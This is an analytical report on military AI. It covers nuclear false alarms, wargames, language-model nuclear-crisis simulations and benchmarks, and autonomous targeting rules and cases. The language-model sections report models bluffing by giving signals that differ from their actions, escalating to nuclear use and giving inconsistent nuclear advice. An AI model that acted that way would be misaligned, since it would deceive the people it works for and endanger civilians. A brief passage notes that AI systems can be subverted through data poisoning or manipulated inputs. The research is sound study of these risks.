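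Declassified documents listed in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) show that American systems also gave false warnings of Soviet attacks, which put American forces on alert in 1979 and 1980. People caught these errors in time, but only after forces had begun to react.

### What better warning could do

AI might have helped Petrov. The chance that an alarm is real depends on how likely an attack is. Suppose that on a quiet day the chance of an attack is 1 in 100,000, that satellites would detect 99 percent of attacks, and that they raise a false alarm on one day in 1,000. False alarms are then about a hundred times as common as true ones, so an alarm has only about a 1 percent chance of being real. Suppose also that radars have the same error rates, that their errors are independent of the satellites', and that a crisis raises the daily chance of an attack to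 1 in 1,000.

| Situation | What the sensors report | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet day | Satellite alarm, no radar report yet | 1% |
| Quiet day | Satellite alarm, radar finds nothing | 0.01% |
| Quiet day | Both raise an alarm | 91% |
| Crisis | Satellite alarm, no radar report yet | 50% |
| Crisis | Satellite alarm, radar finds nothing | 1% |

The last two rows show how good warning helps in a crisis. A leader who has only the satellite report thinks there is a 50 percent chance that missiles are coming. If the radar report arrives in time, the chance falls to 1 percent and the leader can wait. Software that compared more kinds of evidence more quickly would give leaders that reassurance earlier. If it cut the time needed to assess an alarm from ten minutes to two, they would have eight more minutes to think, telephone the other government or wait for the first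 predicted impact.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* argues that programs that learn from past data would treat war as a rare event, because it is one, so they should be slow to conclude that a surveillance flight means an attack. It also argues that critics of military AI often overlook how more information can reduce tension. This is plausible for routine events, but because war is rare, the programs have almost no examples of real attacks to learn from, and past frequencies are a poor guide in a crisis.

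Combining the evidence in one program also creates a weakness, because a flaw in the program can make two good sensors seem to agree. If such a flaw produced a false double alarm on one day in 10,000, the 91 percent in the table would fall to about 9 percent. According to RAND (2020), many experts feared that an enemy could subvert even a very capable AI by hacking it, poisoning its training data or manipulating its inputs. A great power planning an attack would want to hide it, but a third party might have a reason to fake one.

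The extra minutes from faster warning also help only if leaders get them. A general staff could instead use them to launch sooner, which would leave its rival less time too. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz suggests that even the United States and China might agree to keep people involved in early warning, since both want to avoid an accidental war.

### How small risks add up

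A warning system has to avoid disaster every year for as long as the rivalry lasts, so a 1 percent annual risk of disaster means a risk of about 40 percent over 50 years.

The yearly risk depends on the number of serious false alarms and the chance that people act on one. AI may reduce the first but raise the second, because people may stop questioning a system that is nearly always right. Leaders under stress are prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgment. Arms Control Today lists this bias among the main dangers of AI in nuclear operations.

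| Invented case | Serious false alarms per decade | Chance that people act on one | Yearly risk | Risk over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, sceptical officers | 2 | 5% | 1% | 39% |
| AI halves the alarms, but people trust it more | 1 | 20% | 2% | 64% |
| AI cuts the alarms tenfold, and people stay sceptical | 0.2 | 5% | 0.1% | 5% |

A more accurate system can therefore make war more likely if it leaves the country without officers like Stanislav Petrov, who in 1983 correctly judged a Soviet warning of incoming American missiles to be false. It can also make war much less likely. Which happens depends on training and habits as much as on software.

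The last column of the table assumes that the yearly risk stays the same for 50 years. If a government started at 1 percent and halved the yearly risk every decade by fixing what had gone wrong, the 50-year risk would be about 18 percent instead of 39. The Soviet Union's extra satellite was one such fix. But armed forces that replace their software every few months may lose part of this benefit, because an update that removes old faults can also introduce new ones that no crisis has yet exposed.

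### What happened when people played with machines

RAND tested the effects of machine speed in a wargame, which it reported in 2020 in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. In the imagined future, China was the dominant power in East Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and everyone had autonomous weapons. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research body, retells the moves:

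1. American hackers cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's AI decision-support system, with little effect.
2. Japan and the United States held an exercise near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy. China only watched.
3. On its AI's instructions, China blockaded one Japanese port with one destroyer. The American players saw no point in this, and the blockade failed.
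4. China turned to submarines and drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and an uncrewed cargo ship sank.
5. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines. China shot down their uncrewed aircraft.
6. Japan and the United States sank a Chinese submarine with a crew, causing the first deaths.
7. China fired missiles at both fleets, which withdrew with damage and casualties. The American side said that it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

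Yuna Wong, who led the study, recalls in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the first deaths made it "a different game after that". She also says the machines escalated in ways people did not expect and could not manage.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Judging by the moves, misunderstanding mattered at least as much. The Americans could not tell what the single destroyer was meant to signal, and the Chinese side seems to have thought that destroying uncrewed ships and aircraft was a low-risk way to apply pressure. Lin-Greenberg's players had reacted little to the loss of one drone, but in RAND's game several such losses in a row ended with an attack on a crewed submarine. Restraint after a single loss may therefore be a poor guide to behavior in a long crisis.

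The researchers thought that escalation was least likely when people made the decisions and machines did the fighting, and most likely when machines made the decisions and people did the fighting. In the game, Japan and the United States were closer to the first arrangement and China to the second, but China kept the initiative. That gives a cautious government a reason to copy a less cautious one. This was one game with one group of players, so it can show how such a war might start but not how often one would.

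In 2023 CSIS, an American think tank, put 29 people with at least ten years of national security experience through a simulated crisis between two invented nuclear powers. It randomly divided them into two groups and told only one group how far the rival had adopted AI. Each player chose three responses from a list of 24. The two groups' choices did not differ significantly in the opening crisis, and over 60 percent of the players in each group combined several kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and military moves. The group that was not told about the rival's AI talked more about diplomacy, because its members wanted to clear up the uncertainty.

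CSIS takes this as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory, and it does provide some support. But with about 15 players in a group, a difference of 30 percentage points could easily fail to reach statistical significance. Players also made every decision at their own pace, so the experiment tested how they react to a rival's AI but not the main worry about machine speed, which is that nobody will get the chance to react.

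### Language models as leaders

Researchers have since had language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play wargames. Two studies from 2024 started this work. Rivera and colleagues had several models run invented countries and found that most of them escalated, suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues gave models the same American-Chinese wargame that human experts had played. The models' answers overlapped considerably with the experts' but could be more aggressive, and they changed with details of the scenario. When the models simulated a discussion between players, the simulated players hardly responded to one another.

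In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as leaders of two invented nuclear powers. The powers were loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

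Both models moved at the same time. Each turn, they assessed the situation and predicted what the opponent would do. Each then announced an intention, which Payne calls the signal, and separately chose an action. The action could differ from the signal, so the models could bluff. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender through conventional fighting to full nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions of the actions, not the scores of up to 1,000 that Payne gave them.

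Payne also built in accidents. An action at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming one to three steps more violent than the model had chosen. The model was told that this was an accident, but its opponent was shown only the more violent action.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
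| Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Full nuclear war by choice | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Full nuclear war through the accident rule | 0 | 2 | 0 |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included threats and alerts as well as attacks. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting position.

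Deadlines changed GPT-5.2 the most. Without one, it was so restrained that its opponents learned to exploit it. With one, the median of its most violent action per game rose from 175 (nuclear alerts and posturing) to 900 (beyond an explicit threat of all-out nuclear attack). It lost six games, including all four without a deadline. If deadlines made no difference, the chance that all four would be among the six losses is about 3 percent. But the games with deadlines also had different stories, so Payne cannot be sure that the deadlines caused the change.

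Gemini deliberately chose one of the three full nuclear wars, by the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike. The other two occurred when the accident rule escalated lesser choices by GPT-5.2. One was a final nuclear warning, and the other was a series of nuclear strikes on military targets that it described as "strictly limited". Payne says in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose full nuclear war, but he makes clear in the main text that it did not.

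Payne set the accident rate himself, so the two accidental wars aren't evidence of how often real weapons would misfire. But the models deliberately escalated to levels of violence at which a small accident could end in catastrophe. The risk of an accident also accumulated over the course of a crisis. An average game had about 13 nuclear-level actions, each with a 10 percent chance of an accident, so about 75 percent of games would be expected to have at least one accident. The actual figure was 86 percent.

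### What Payne's game can show

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. Each turn, the side that chose the more violent action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A side that made a concession therefore lost ground almost automatically. Nuclear attacks wore down both sides' forces, but the scoring did not account for millions of civilian deaths. Some scenarios described the opportunity as one that might never come again, and one of the two leaders the models played had a high tolerance for risk written into the role. A human player who wanted to win might also have used nuclear weapons quickly, but Payne had no human players for comparison.

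The 25 percent figure is also weaker evidence against deterrence than it looks. Every game began with a crisis already under way, so the results could not include crises that fear had prevented. The models mostly used nuclear threats to make the other side retreat, which is called compellence and is usually harder than deterrence.

Two games in which models played against themselves bear more directly on Nobel's argument. Claude's two copies rated each other's threats as highly credible, yet they escalated to nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and the game ended by the seventh. GPT-5.2's two copies also found each other credible, but they played all 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear posturing. Believing the other side's threats (premise 3) did not by itself produce caution. However, each result comes from a single game, and Payne himself says that 21 games are too few for firm statistics.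 An article in War on the Rocks argues that researchers should calibrate both the AI players and the games before anyone relies on the results.

The simulation does show that these models could bluff, plan and pursue a goal through many turns of a crisis, and that they followed the incentives they faced to the point of nuclear war. An officer who asks a model how to win may get advice that doesn't take the risk of escalation into account.

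### Asking for advice instead

Language models are more likely to advise armed forces than to lead countries. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested them as advisers. The team, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, had experts write 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. It turned these into 9,514 questions by varying the country that the model advised and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each question five times, choosing from a fixed list of options shown in random order, which produced about 380,000 answers.

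In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these answers were threats. Gemini recommended using a nuclear weapon most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers, and Claude never did. Gemini was also the model most likely to advise no escalation.

When asked the same escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43 percent of cases. For 24 percent of questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On average, the models chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that this difference need not be bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. Adding sentences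 about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear recommendations by up to 8 percentage points for one model and hardly changed it for several others.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that a model's advice on whether to launch can depend on the language of the question. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a game against an opponent that had no nuclear weapons. Launching always won and carried no risk of retaliation, and the instructions never mentioned ethics or civilians. Each model faced each version 30 times. When its side was already winning, so that a launch was pointless, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still recommended one in 40 percent of runs in English and none in Japanese, while Gemini Pro 3.1 did so in 53 percent of runs in English and 13 percent in Japanese. When the sides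 were level, Claude recommended launching in 93 percent of runs in English and 17 percent in Japanese.

The language the model reasoned in made the bigger difference. In a follow-up using a question in English, Claude Sonnet launched 93 percent of the time when instructed to reason in English and 37 percent when instructed to reason in Japanese. Its reasoning in Japanese often raised moral concerns about the attack unprompted. Five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language, so the effect appears only in some of the models that already launched less often. Touchent presented the task as an academic board game because several models refused to answer direct questions about a nuclear strike, so the results are a poor guide to what an AI adviser would say about a real war.

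All three studies included GPT-5.2, so its results show how much the task matters.

| Test of GPT-5.2 | How often it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| Payne's game without a deadline | In 17% of games |
| Payne's game with a deadline | In every game |
| Advice to a real country in Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios | In under 2% of answers |
| Last move of Touchent's game, where launching always wins | In 93 to 100% of runs |

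Part of the gap arises because a game offers many chances to use nuclear weapons. A 2 percent chance in each of 20 turns gives a 33 percent chance of at least one use. Most of the gap probably comes from the goal the model is given. GPT-5.2 almost never recommended a nuclear attack when it was asked what a country should do, but nearly always launched one when it was told in the rules that an attack would win and have no downside. No single number from these studies can therefore measure how dangerous a model is.

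OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced all three models in Payne's games with more capable ones. Jensen's team and Touchent both tested newer versions of Claude and Gemini than Payne did, but none of the three studies covers the leading models of late 2026. Payne wrote in February that follow-up work was under way. More capable models will not necessarily be more cautious, since Gemini gave the most consistent advice on escalation in the benchmark and also recommended nuclear use most often.

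People can reject bad advice, and according to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including Russia, have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. But those promises do not cover who writes the list of options. Arms Control Today warns that commanders under pressure may receive an algorithm-generated menu that leaves out the more creative solutions. Kennedy's advisers gave him a narrow menu in 1962 without any software, but he had days to ask for other ideas. A staff that has only minutes and consults a model once would not discover that the same question might have produced the opposite answer.

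## Human control over who and what is attacked

Armed forces use AI far more often to choose targets than to advise presidents. In a large air campaign, staff may decide to attack hundreds of trucks, buildings and people in one day, and software now finds many of these targets. Premise 5 of Nobel's argument, that the weapons act only as leaders intend, must be true of each of these attacks as well as of the decision to go to war.

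Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on policy for new weapons at the Pentagon, divide an operation into three stages in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (2026). Leaders decide to start the operation, staffs choose targets, sometimes with AI decision support, and then operators use particular weapons against those targets. Horowitz and Kahn think people should ask how much choice a weapon has, rather than simply whether it is autonomous, because autonomy comes in degrees.

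### From sensor data to a strike

Suppose an air force is looking for mobile missile launchers. With AI support, the search might go like this:

1. **Data:** Satellite images, drone video and intercepted radio signals flow into one database.
2. **Detection:** Software marks a vehicle in an image as a probable launcher.
3. **Nomination:** The software compares the vehicle with other evidence, ranks it against other possible targets and proposes it for attack.
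4. **Human review:** Analysts check the identification and look for civilians nearby, lawyers may advise, and a commander approves or rejects the attack.
5. **Strike:** An aircraft, missile or drone attacks the vehicle.
6. **Assessment:** Analysts study new images to see what the attack destroyed, and the result goes back into the database.

A person makes the decision in step 4, but usually sees only what the software selected in steps 2 and 3. Errors can also go uncorrected through the whole process. If the database has the wrong address for a headquarters, an accurate missile will hit the wrong building. An analyst who sees a burnt-out lorry in step 6 may record a success without learning that the lorry never carried a missile. If engineers later train the software on that record, the software will learn to select similar lorries.

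The United States does much of this work with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that grew out of Project Maven. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, Maven was built for intelligence and targeting. It gives staffs a shared picture of the enemy, but it does not plan missions or direct thousands of drones at once. In March 2026 the Pentagon made it a programme of record.

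Shinde wrote for the Lowy Institute that Maven speeds up targeting decisions tenfold without sacrificing analytical judgement. Speed is easy to measure, but testing the claim about judgement would require comparing the mistakes staffs make with and without Maven, which Shinde did not do.

Ukraine's equivalent, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in the Donbas. It now combines drone video, satellite images, acoustic sensor data and reports that civilians send through a chatbot. It also tracks whose drone is where, which matters to an army with about 400 types of drone.

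### Three degrees of control

A person can approve each attack, supervise the weapon and veto attacks if necessary, or set limits before launch and not intervene afterwards.

| Form of control | What the person does | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Says yes before each attack | Anduril's Altius drones, as the company described their use in 2023 | Needs time and a working radio link |
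| Supervision | Stops an attack that looks wrong | Ship guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles | The person may have only seconds to notice a mistake |
| Limits set beforehand | Chooses the area, the time and the kind of target | Israel's Harpy, which has hunted enemy radars since the early 1990s | The situation may change after launch |

Specialists often describe these arrangements as having a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. War on the Rocks objects that this wrongly suggests people continuously oversee ordinary weapons; a gunner, for example, cannot call back a shell after firing it. On this view, what matters is that an accountable person uses good judgment before releasing the weapon.

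The same weapon can operate under more than one kind of control. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) reports that the Altius can carry out a whole mission by itself, but its operators decided on each attack. A rival who captured one could learn what it can do, but not how much freedom its owner normally gives it.

Jamming pushes armies towards the bottom row of the table. Bondar and Mande call the radio link a tether, because most drones become useless once the enemy jams it. Ukraine partly solved this problem when it attacked airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025. Its operators picked the targets on their screens, but the drones could continue the attack after losing the signal. An army that insists on approving every attack may therefore have drones that stop working in the kind of war they were meant to deter.

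### The American rule

In January 2023 the Pentagon reissued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), which requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate by itself. The rule does not require a human in the loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that, "contrary to a number of news reports", American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

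The directive requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three to approve them again before the forces receive them. Developers must test each weapon against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or get further instructions. Supervised defences of bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks need no senior review, provided they target objects and not people.

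On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also calls for military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". The deadline fell in early September. In mid-November, an AFP report in Gulf News, *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026), still described the American standard as appropriate levels of human judgment.

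Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth that a rapid rewrite could endanger American troops and allies, and asked how he would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing or reduced human judgment. The danger is real because the American rule relies heavily on what happens before launch. If nobody has to approve each attack, much of the confidence that the weapon will choose correctly has to come from testing. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee has voted to write the human-judgment requirement into law, which would make it harder for a later secretary to drop.

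Funding for autonomous weapons is growing quickly. According to Bondar and Mande, the Pentagon's new group for autonomous warfare began in late 2025 with $225 million, and the budget request for 2027 was about $54 billion.

The directive covers weapons, so it leaves out software such as Maven. Bondar and Mande want it to cover such software too, because software that picks the target makes the decision that matters, whichever weapon is then used. Horowitz and Kahn answer that decision support is not a weapon, since people decide whether to act on its proposals. Their distinction is sound as long as those people really do decide, and their ability to do so depends on how many proposals they receive and how many are wrong.

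### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a city has 1,000,000 people, of whom 1,000 are combatants. A program correctly classifies 99 percent of the combatants and 99 percent of the civilians. It flags 990 combatants, but also 1 percent of the 999,000 civilians, or 9,990 people. Only 9 percent of the 10,980 people flagged are combatants. An analyst who spent one minute on each would need 183 hours to review them all.

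In general, if b is the share of combatants in the population, s the share of combatants that the program flags and f the share of civilians that it flags by mistake, then

share of flagged people who are combatants = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

When combatants are a tiny share of the population (b), even a small rate of wrongly flagging civilians (f) means that many of the people flagged are civilians. For nine in ten of the people it flags to be combatants, this program could wrongly flag no more than about one civilian in 9,000. The next table shows how the results would change with different checks, or if the army used the same program somewhere else.

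| Situation | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged | Share who are combatants |
|---|---|---|---|
| City, no further check | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| City, reviewer clears half of the civilians | 990 | 4,995 | 17% |
| City, second source that is also 99 percent accurate | 980 | 100 | 91% |
| Front line, 900 combatants among 1,000 people | 891 | 1 | Over 99% |

The third row assumes that the two sources make unrelated mistakes. This may be true of a phone record and a camera, but it probably isn't true of two programs trained on the same images. In the last row, the program is no more accurate than before, but there are hardly any civilians left for it to mistake for soldiers. It would still flag soldiers who were wounded or trying to surrender, even though the law of war protects them.

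An accuracy figure is therefore of little use for judging a targeting system unless one knows where the army will use it. The figures in the second row also depend on the reviewer clearing half of the civilians, and a reviewer may clear far fewer.

### Do reviewers catch the mistakes?

Experiments on automation bias suggest that people often fail to correct a machine, even when they have the information to do so. In 1999 the psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues asked students to monitor the instruments in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer that warned them of most events. These students missed about 41 percent of the events the computer failed to report, while students without a computer missed about 3 percent of the same events. When the computer gave a wrong instruction that the other instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

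A study by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2024, used a task closer to targeting. Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to identify one of them as enemy or civilian and decide whether to fire a missile at it. They could change their answers after hearing a robot's advice, which they did not know was random. When the robot disagreed with them, they reversed their judgment in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent. The researchers had told them that the robot could be wrong and had shown them pictures of civilians harmed by drone strikes.

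The participants in both studies were mostly students or other members of the public, and their mistakes had no consequences. Trained officers might do better. The images in the second study also disappeared within moments, so participants had more reason to doubt their memories than an analyst who can replay a video would.

Horowitz and Kahn ran a much larger experiment, also published in 2024, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft and could revise their answers after advice from a human analyst or an AI. People who knew almost nothing about AI tended to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew the most. Training should therefore help, but a short introductory course could make officers overconfident in the software.

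### What happened in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

In Ukraine, drones now carry out about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, and software that recognises targets or helps with navigation is routine. It is much less clear how often machines choose their own targets. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has yet fielded a drone that is autonomous from start to finish, and that Russia has come closest with its V2U. But later in the same paper they write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The claim that the V2U can find, choose and attack a target on its own comes from Ukrainian intelligence, which has seen the wreckage but has an interest in how the world regards Russian weapons.

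*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a 2024 attack near Bakhmut in which a swarm of ten Ukrainian drones killed at least two soldiers, probably the first people killed by autonomous drones. The evidence that AI identified the targets is the account of the drones' maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who said "we know everything will be dead" in the chosen area.

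In July 2026 a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Rosenquist (2026), in *Autonomous Weapons Are a Global Threat to Civilians and Require International Cooperation*, summarises a New York Times investigation of the attack. Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia computer in the wreckage and concluded that operators had sent the drone to the area, where its software selected the target. The deaths are established and the conclusion about the software is plausible, but the computer is stronger evidence that the drone could select a target than that it did so in this attack.

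A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya that attacked retreating troops without a data link to an operator. The manufacturer denies that the drones acted autonomously.

Israel has acknowledged using AI to propose targets in Gaza. In November 2023 its military described a system called Habsora, or "the Gospel", that helped it produce targets quickly. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that year that such a system had produced 100 targets a day, whereas analysts had previously produced about 50 a year.

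The most serious allegations concern another system, Lavender. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to these officers, reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that the target was a man, although the army knew that about 10 percent of the names were wrong. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It called the system a database for comparing intelligence sources and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

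If the officers are right, about 3,700 of the people on the list should not have been there. The list would still be far more accurate than the one in the invented city, where 91 percent of the flagged people were civilians, but spending 20 seconds checking that each person is a man would catch few of these errors. Outsiders cannot check either account without the records.

Horowitz and Kahn confirm that US Central Command used Maven in the 2026 war against Iran. AFP quotes Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy as saying that the Americans attacked "as many as 1,000 targets per day". Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a French researcher, asked in the same article how anyone could ensure that the operator was more than a "rubber stamp" for the machine.

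Reviewers could have reached this figure without being careless. If each target took one analyst an hour, 125 analysts working eight-hour shifts could review 1,000 a day. Planners had also had years to study air bases and missile sites before the war. Review is more likely to be rushed for targets that appear during the fighting, such as a truck that may leave within minutes. The Americans have not disclosed how they divided their time between the two kinds of target.

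AFP also reports that analysts think the United States used autonomous weapons in Iran, but does not identify the weapons. As of July, Just Security had found no reports that American forces had deployed offensive autonomous weapons. These accounts may differ partly because people use "autonomous weapons" for a wide range of systems, including missiles that fly themselves to known coordinates and drones that choose whom to kill.

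### Who is responsible for a mistake

Critics fear that when a machine kills the wrong people, nobody will be responsible. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that international law governs human decisions and does not cover killings in which no person chose the target. If an officer launches a drone at a group of soldiers and it hits a petrol station instead, neither the officer nor the programmer intended that.

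War on the Rocks assigns responsibility to whoever authorised the weapon. This works well for a missile that reaches its target within minutes, but less well the more freedom the weapon has. Just Security describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade sends a drone swarm to attack a particular formation of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one, and whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible for an unlawful attack on something else.

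The commander's knowledge quickly goes out of date. Tanks driving at 30 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 10 kilometres after 20 minutes, an area of about 314 square kilometres. After 40 minutes, the area is about 1,250 square kilometres. A commander can reasonably answer for what is in a field that a drone filmed a minute ago, but hardly for everything in an area that large. Strict limits on time and area therefore do more for accountability than a general statement that humans remain responsible.

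Governments word the general statement differently. France, for example, requires "appropriate control" by a commander and bans fully autonomous lethal weapons but permits partly autonomous ones. The Cove, a professional website of the Australian Army, identifies three such wordings among Australia's military partners, all based on the same law.

Deterrence depends more on the responsibility of the state than on the guilt of an individual officer. If an autonomous weapon sinks a country's ship, that country's government will blame the state that launched the weapon, whether or not a court could convict anyone.

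### Precision, fatigue and the number of strikes

Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that people make terrible mistakes too. Shinde, setting out their case, notes that machines do not get tired or feel rage or a desire for revenge. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) argues for human judgment, but its opening scene shows why armies want help from machines. In August 2009, Ramos's platoon of US Army Rangers was twenty hours into a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan.

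Accidents with older automated weapons support both sides of the argument over human control. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's computers had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American jet, killing three airmen. The British crew died because the Patriot system wrongly classified their aircraft as a missile and its operators accepted the classification.

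A machine should therefore be compared with the people who would otherwise do the same job. But a more accurate machine can still cause more deaths if it also makes attacks easier. Suppose a staff without AI carries out 50 strikes a day and 10 percent hit the wrong target, so it makes five mistakes a day. If AI reduces the error rate to 4 percent but raises the number of strikes to 500, the staff makes 20. Supporters of military AI can answer that the extra strikes may end the war sooner. That may be true in some wars, but it has to be shown, since Israel and Ukraine have both used AI in wars that lasted for years.

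### Where general-purpose models come in

Many people now worry that armed forces will put frontier models in charge of weapons. Horowitz and Kahn consider this a separate problem from autonomous weapons. A drone needs a small program that runs on its onboard computer and does a narrow task well. They do not yet see how a large language model would make the drone more useful, and testing one thoroughly enough would be far harder because it can do many other things. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose company lost its Pentagon business over limits on such uses, also says that frontier systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons".

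The separation is useful because it stops people from judging a radar-hunting drone by the failings of a chatbot, but it is less complete for decision support. Claude had a part in preparing the strikes on Iran, and military staff can ask a general-purpose model to summarise intelligence or compare possible targets. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, models often changed their answer when asked the same question about escalation again. A model that was as inconsistent about targets might recommend attacking a truck in one run and leaving it alone in the next. Staff can easily catch that kind of error by asking several times, but they have to check the original evidence to catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

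### Mistakes, ceasefires and denial

Even when both sides want to limit a war, their success depends on each understanding what the other means by an attack. On 7 May 1999, during the war over Kosovo, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, told Congress that the intended target was a Yugoslav arms agency, that the CIA had located it in the wrong building, and that the databases meant to prevent such errors did not show the embassy's real address. The Chinese government did not accept the explanation, and crowds attacked the American embassy in Beijing.

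The bombs worked, but the targeting process failed, and the United States could not convince China that the attack was a mistake. A government that blamed its software would find it even harder to convince a rival, because it would want to keep the software secret. Detailed records might help if the government were willing to share them, but during a war between the two countries, the rival would probably retaliate before seeing them.

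Weapons that nobody can recall make it harder to stop fighting. Suppose two governments agree on a ceasefire at noon, but at 11:55 one of them launched drones with no radio link and enough battery for 40 minutes. Attacks could continue until 12:35. An underwater drone that can patrol for weeks could sink a ship long after the ceasefire began. Each attack after the ceasefire weakens assurance, because the other side was promised safety if it stopped fighting. A built-in time limit helps even without a radio link, since both governments then know when the last weapon will stop attacking.

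Reliable autonomous weapons could strengthen deterrence by denial. Suppose a defender has 500 drones to stop a landing on an island, and the attacker expects jamming to disable 80 percent of them. Only 100 would reach the fleet. If the drones could recognise ships without a radio link, and jamming disabled only 40 percent, 300 would reach it. The prospect of facing 300 drones might well deter an attacker who had been willing to face 100.

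The sea is also one of the easier places to keep such weapons under control. A warship is large and looks little like a person or a car, and the defender can restrict the drones to a stretch of sea for a few hours after the invasion starts. Civilian ships would still be in danger, especially as China has practised moving troops on commercial ferries. But the share of real targets would be far higher than in a city, so a program of the same accuracy would make far fewer mistakes. The AI weapons best suited to stopping an invasion are therefore also among those most likely to attack only what their owners intend.

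## Arms races and whether rivals can agree on limits

Drones that could sink a landing fleet take years to build, and the rival sees the buildup as it happens. Premise 6 of Nobel's argument is that acquiring the weapons does not itself bring on war. This premise can fail if the buildup frightens a rival into arming and perhaps fighting, or if one side attacks early because it expects to be weaker later.

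The second danger was real in 1914. German generals expected Russia's rearmament programme to make it too strong to defeat by about 1917. According to the German foreign minister's later account, the chief of the general staff urged him in the spring of 1914 to bring about a war soon. Suppose a country would win a war over some territory with probability 0.6 today but 0.3 in ten years, and its losses from the war would equal 0.1 of the territory's value. Fighting is then worth 0.5 of the territory's value to it now, but only 0.2 in ten years. The rival can promise to be generous later, but once it is stronger it will have little reason to keep the promise.

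### When arming deters and when it provokes

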